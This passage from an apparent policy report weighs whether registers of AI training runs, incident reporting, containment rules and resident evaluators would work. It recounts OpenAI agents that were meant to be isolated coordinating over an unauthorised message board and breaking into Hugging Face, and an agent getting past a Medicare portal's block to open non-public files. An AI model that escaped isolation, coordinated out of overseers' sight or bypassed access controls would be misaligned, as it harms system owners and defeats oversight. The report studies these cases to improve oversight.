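China's filing system is the most likely to have prevented harm, because the regulator can keep a service off the market. The system had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025, according to Pi, Li and Singh's *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026). But they say they did not assess whether it works, and they are unsure whether officials can verify the detailed documents organisations submit. The public part of the list gives little early warning. DeepSeek had only two entries, and the first appeared seven months before the company released R1.

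### How many organisations comply

New York City has the most informative compliance figures. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote unless the tool has been audited for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains.

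In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18, or 4.6%. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that employers who did comply often buried the information among other disclosures or wrote it in jargon. It also mentions a crowd-sourced tracker with audits from 25 companies.

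*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so the 4.6% is not a compliance rate. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 used a tool that the law covers. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of them did, but only 9% if 200 did.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found 17 potential violations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. An authority may therefore report few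 violations because it is bad at finding them.

The city could not rely on complaints either. It received only two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company. The comptroller's office said in a release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that job applicants often don't know that software has screened them. The city had the most trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing.

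Britain's central government has done better at getting its own departments to register. Pi and colleagues found that its register of public-sector algorithms had fewer than ten records in 2022 and about 80 in 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, reports 125 by April 2026. Registration became compulsory for central government during this period, but departments that don't register face no penalty.

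The British government also met its target of publishing, by the end of 2025, every relevant tool that its departments had identified as of that March, but this doesn't show how many tools the departments missed. New York City has the same problem with its list of the AI tools that city agencies use. According to City & State (2026), a spokesperson pointed out that the latest edition had a record number of entries, while the state's auditors objected that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools. The list could have grown because agencies reported their tools more fully or only because they used more AI.

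Like the hiring law, a register of training runs would cover private companies that may prefer not to file, but a compute threshold would leave them less room to decide that the rules don't apply to them.

### Would an entry have prevented the attack on Hugging Face?

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents supposedly isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

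If OpenAI had registered the training of the two models that powered the agents in as much detail as Example AI did, the authority would have known before July that the models existed, how much compute their training had used and which hacking tests the company planned. It would not have known how OpenAI separated the test computers from the internet, because the entry would have covered training and the attack happened during an evaluation.

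An official could still have asked about this. But to prevent the attack, the official would have had to think of the question, find the weakness, and get OpenAI to fix it before 11 July. If each of the first two steps had a one in three chance, the entry would have prevented the attack at most one time in nine. Those chances are guesses, but they may be generous, since OpenAI's own staff had evidently believed the agents were isolated. In Europe, the official could not have forced the company to do anything, because the attack ended 20 days before the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

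The entry might have been more useful after the attack. Between 16 and 20 July, an authority with an emergency number for every company testing a strong hacking model could have asked them all to check their logs. This might have identified the attacker a few days sooner.

### Would an entry have helped in Australia?

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the block and opened non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. OpenAI learned of the breach in August. On 10 September it emailed a public mailbox that researchers use to report security flaws, and on 15 September the agency that runs the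 portal informed Australia's cyber security centre.

An Australian official would have learned almost nothing useful from an entry for the training run. The entry would have listed the model's compute and planned tests, but not the websites an agent might visit. If the agent was still in training or testing, a field about internet access might have prompted the official to ask a question. But the official would have had to ask the same question about many harmless projects, and OpenAI might have filed the entry only in the United States.

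Incident reporting would have made much more difference. Eighty-four days passed between the break-in and the email. OpenAI didn't know about the break-in for the first 44 to 74 of them, depending on when in August it found out, and no reporting rule could have shortened that period. The company then took 10 to 40 days to tell the government. A 72-hour deadline, like New York's, would have brought the warning forward by one to five weeks. The news took another five days to reach the cyber security centre. A staffed register office could have saved most of those days just by having a known address for urgent reports.

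Such a rule would have to cover incidents that do little damage. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact of this incident "relatively minor", so a duty to report only critical incidents might have missed it. According to Piper Alderman, the government's review recommended considering compulsory, time-limited reports on misaligned behaviour and on cyber incidents involving agents. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that the prime minister has accepted all the review's recommendations.

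Companies may be reluctant to report incidents if they expect the reports to be used against them. After this incident the government sought advice on whether to involve the police. An Australian parliamentary committee has recommended expanding "limited use protections", which restrict how the authorities can use a company's voluntary disclosure in enforcement. The government accepted a recommendation to explore something similar, but didn't mention this when it announced its plans for a law. Too much protection would let a careless company escape punishment by confessing, but companies would have a reason to investigate slowly if they had too little.

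A containment rule could have prevented both incidents, but only if somebody had tested whether the barriers worked. OpenAI already meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In the Australian case, a ban on live internet access would have kept the agent away from the portal if it was in training or testing. The ban would be impractical for agents that customers use, because many need the internet to do their jobs. Government departments can also reduce the risk, and Australia has ordered its departments to look for weaknesses in their computer systems by March 2027, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

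A resident evaluator at OpenAI might have noticed the agents' unauthorised message board in July, or found the June break-in before the company did. But nobody can read 70,000 messages as they arrive, and OpenAI's employees, who had at least as much access, took a week to connect their agents to the attack. The evaluator would have needed good software for monitoring the agents and the authority to stop them.

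| Measure | Hugging Face, July | Australian portal, June |
|---|---|---|
| Entry for the training run | Small chance of a useful question beforehand; perhaps faster identification | Almost nothing relevant |
| Report within 72 hours of discovery | By 23 July, a week after Hugging Face had gone public | 7 to 37 days earlier than the actual email |
| Containment rule, with tests of the barriers | Could have prevented it if the tests had found the weakness | Could have prevented it if the agent was in training or testing |
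| Resident evaluator | Might have noticed the agents' messages | Might have found the break-in before August |

Both incidents are a hard test for a register of training runs, because neither depended on a run unknown to the authorities. An entry would matter more if an unfamiliar company were secretly training a dangerous model. No such incident has come to light, but we might never hear of a secret run that caused no visible harm.

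### What to measure instead of catastrophes

Catastrophes are too rare for an authority to test a register by counting them, but four other measures could give useful results within about two years.

The share of eligible runs that developers have registered shows how complete the register is. It is the hardest of the four measures to calculate, because the authority has to estimate how many runs are unregistered.

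Random audits like those described earlier can show how often entries are wrong. The authority should define a serious error in advance, such as a compute figure wrong by more than half or a failed safety test the developer left out.

To count the decisions that register entries have changed, the authority has to know what officials would have done without them. Before opening an entry, an official could write down what the office already knows about the project and what it plans to do. If the official then reads the entry and sends inspectors to a company the office hadn't already planned to visit, the entry has changed a decision.

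The fourth measure is how much sooner the authority learns of a run because of the register. Example AI registered its run on 8 January and released the model on 1 September. If officials would otherwise have learned of the run on the release date, registration gave them 236 extra days. If a newspaper had reported the run on 1 March, the gain would be only 52 days. An average should include runs that developers never registered, because counting only the companies that cooperated could overstate the gain.

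All four measures could look good without anyone being safer. For example, an office could send out hundreds of pointless questions to show that its entries changed decisions. The authority should therefore also measure some precursors of harm, such as how often agents get past their barriers in surprise tests and how many days serious security flaws remain unfixed.

### Estimating how many runs are missing

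Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch have marks. An authority can do the same with two lists of models. Suppose developers have registered 40 models, an independent database contains 30, and 24 are on both lists. The estimate is

total models ≈ 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

The register includes 24 of the 30 models in the database, or 80%. If the database is a fair sample of all models, the register covers about 80% of them, so its 40 models imply a total of about 50. The two lists together contain 46 different models (40 + 30 − 24), so coverage can't be higher than 40 out of 46, or 87%. Allowing for chance, the total could be as high as about 55, which would put coverage at 73%.

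The method assumes that models on one list are no more likely than other models to be on the second. This is almost certainly false, because researchers who compile databases find models through announcements, papers and public tests, and companies that publicise a model are also more likely to register it. The lists will therefore overlap more than the method assumes, so it will underestimate the total number of models and overestimate coverage.

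Suppose there are really 70 models, 40 famous and 30 obscure:

| | Famous models | Obscure models | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| On the register | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| In the database | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Expected on both lists | 23.8 | 0.4 | about 24 |

The authority would see the same 40, 30 and 24 as before and conclude that it had 80% coverage, when the true figure would be 57%. Only a fifth of the obscure models, which include those that companies keep for their own use, would be on the register.

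A better second list would come from a source that does not depend on publicity, such as cloud bills or electricity records. The authority could pick some large clusters at random, find out which training runs took place on them, and check how many were registered. This would also count training runs directly rather than models. It would be slow and expensive, but a sample of 30 or 40 runs would be enough to distinguish a nearly complete register from one that missed half of all runs.

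Australia's information commissioner used an independent list to check what government agencies had published about automated decisions. The list came from the laws that allow agencies to make such decisions. Ten agencies with that legal authority didn't mention automated decisions, and nine more mentioned them without confirming whether they used them, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. Another regulator said it did not use AI without human oversight, but an official document showed that its website calculated fees automatically. Some of the ten may not use their powers, so this doesn't prove that they were hiding anything. But the commissioner knew which agencies to ask, which a count of published statements could not have shown.

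### Designing an evaluation

The evaluation should begin a year before the register opens, because nobody can collect a baseline afterwards. During that year, the authority would record every large training run it hears of, and when and how it found out. Outside specialists would test the barriers around agents at the largest developers and record how long security flaws go unfixed. The law should require developers to allow this from the start.

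Once the register opens, the authority can test whether it helps inspectors by randomly assigning each registered project to one of two groups. In the first group, inspectors could use the register entries to decide which projects to visit. In the second, they would choose using only the information the authority would have had without a register, and could read the entries only afterwards. Suppose inspectors made 60 visits in each group and found serious problems on 24 visits in the first and 12 in the second. If the entries made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

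This would measure what the list itself contributes, which the inspection trials in other industries couldn't do. The result would be less certain than the 2% suggests, because many of the projects would belong to the same few companies, and inspectors who find a weakness in one project may look for it in the next. Ignoring an obvious warning for the sake of an experiment would also be wrong, so software could alert officials in both groups whenever a test result crossed a limit. The experiment would then measure only what the rest of the entry added.

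An outside reviewer should check the log of decisions, since the officials who keep it have an interest in showing that their work matters. Suppose the officials credited register entries with 12 safety improvements at developers in a year, and the reviewer thought that five would have happened anyway. If the office cost $2 million a year, each of the other seven would have cost nearly $300,000. Legislators could then ask whether spending the money on extra inspectors would achieve more.

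The log would miss improvements that developers made before they filed, as the Dutch civil servants may have done. To test for this, the authority could add a question to the form for a random half of projects, asking how they would keep agents off the internet, and then have specialists test every project's barriers. If the projects that were asked had better barriers, being asked had helped, even if no official read the answers.

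The authority should measure public confidence in a separate survey. It could tell 1,000 people only that a register exists, and tell another 1,000 what officials check and how often. If 60% of the first group but only 40% of the second thought the authority had the risks under control, much of the confidence would come from a misunderstanding. The margin of error on that 20-point gap would be about four points. The authority should publish the survey alongside the results of the barrier tests and the audits. If confidence rose after the register opened but the barriers were no better, the authority would have reassured people without a measured reduction in risk.

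Legislators should set a review date, perhaps three years after the register opens, and decide before the first entry which results would justify closing it. Otherwise supporters can always ask for more time, and critics can point to whichever measure looks worst. A reasonable rule would depend on why the register was failing:

| Result at the review | What to do |
|---|---|
| Developers have entered fewer than 70% of eligible runs, by an independent count | Improve detection or penalties, and review again after a year |
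| Coverage is good, but more than 10% of audited entries contain serious errors | Spend more on checking, and review again after a year |
| Entries are complete and accurate, but neither they nor the questions on the form have led to safety improvements | Close the register |
| Entries lead to questions, but developers ignore them | Give the authority stronger powers or close the register |
| Entries lead to improvements that would not have happened otherwise | Keep the register, and compare its cost with other ways to get the same result |
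| The authority hasn't collected the evidence | Close the register unless legislators vote to renew it |

The percentages are a matter of judgement, and a legislature that feared secret runs more than wasted paperwork could reasonably choose others. A register that misses half of the runs hasn't been fairly tested, so the rule gives the authority one more year to fix it, but only one. Closure is automatic in the last case so that the officials who run the scheme, who are best able to collect the evidence, can't keep the register open by not collecting it. This may seem harsh, since a useful register could close because an official kept poor records.
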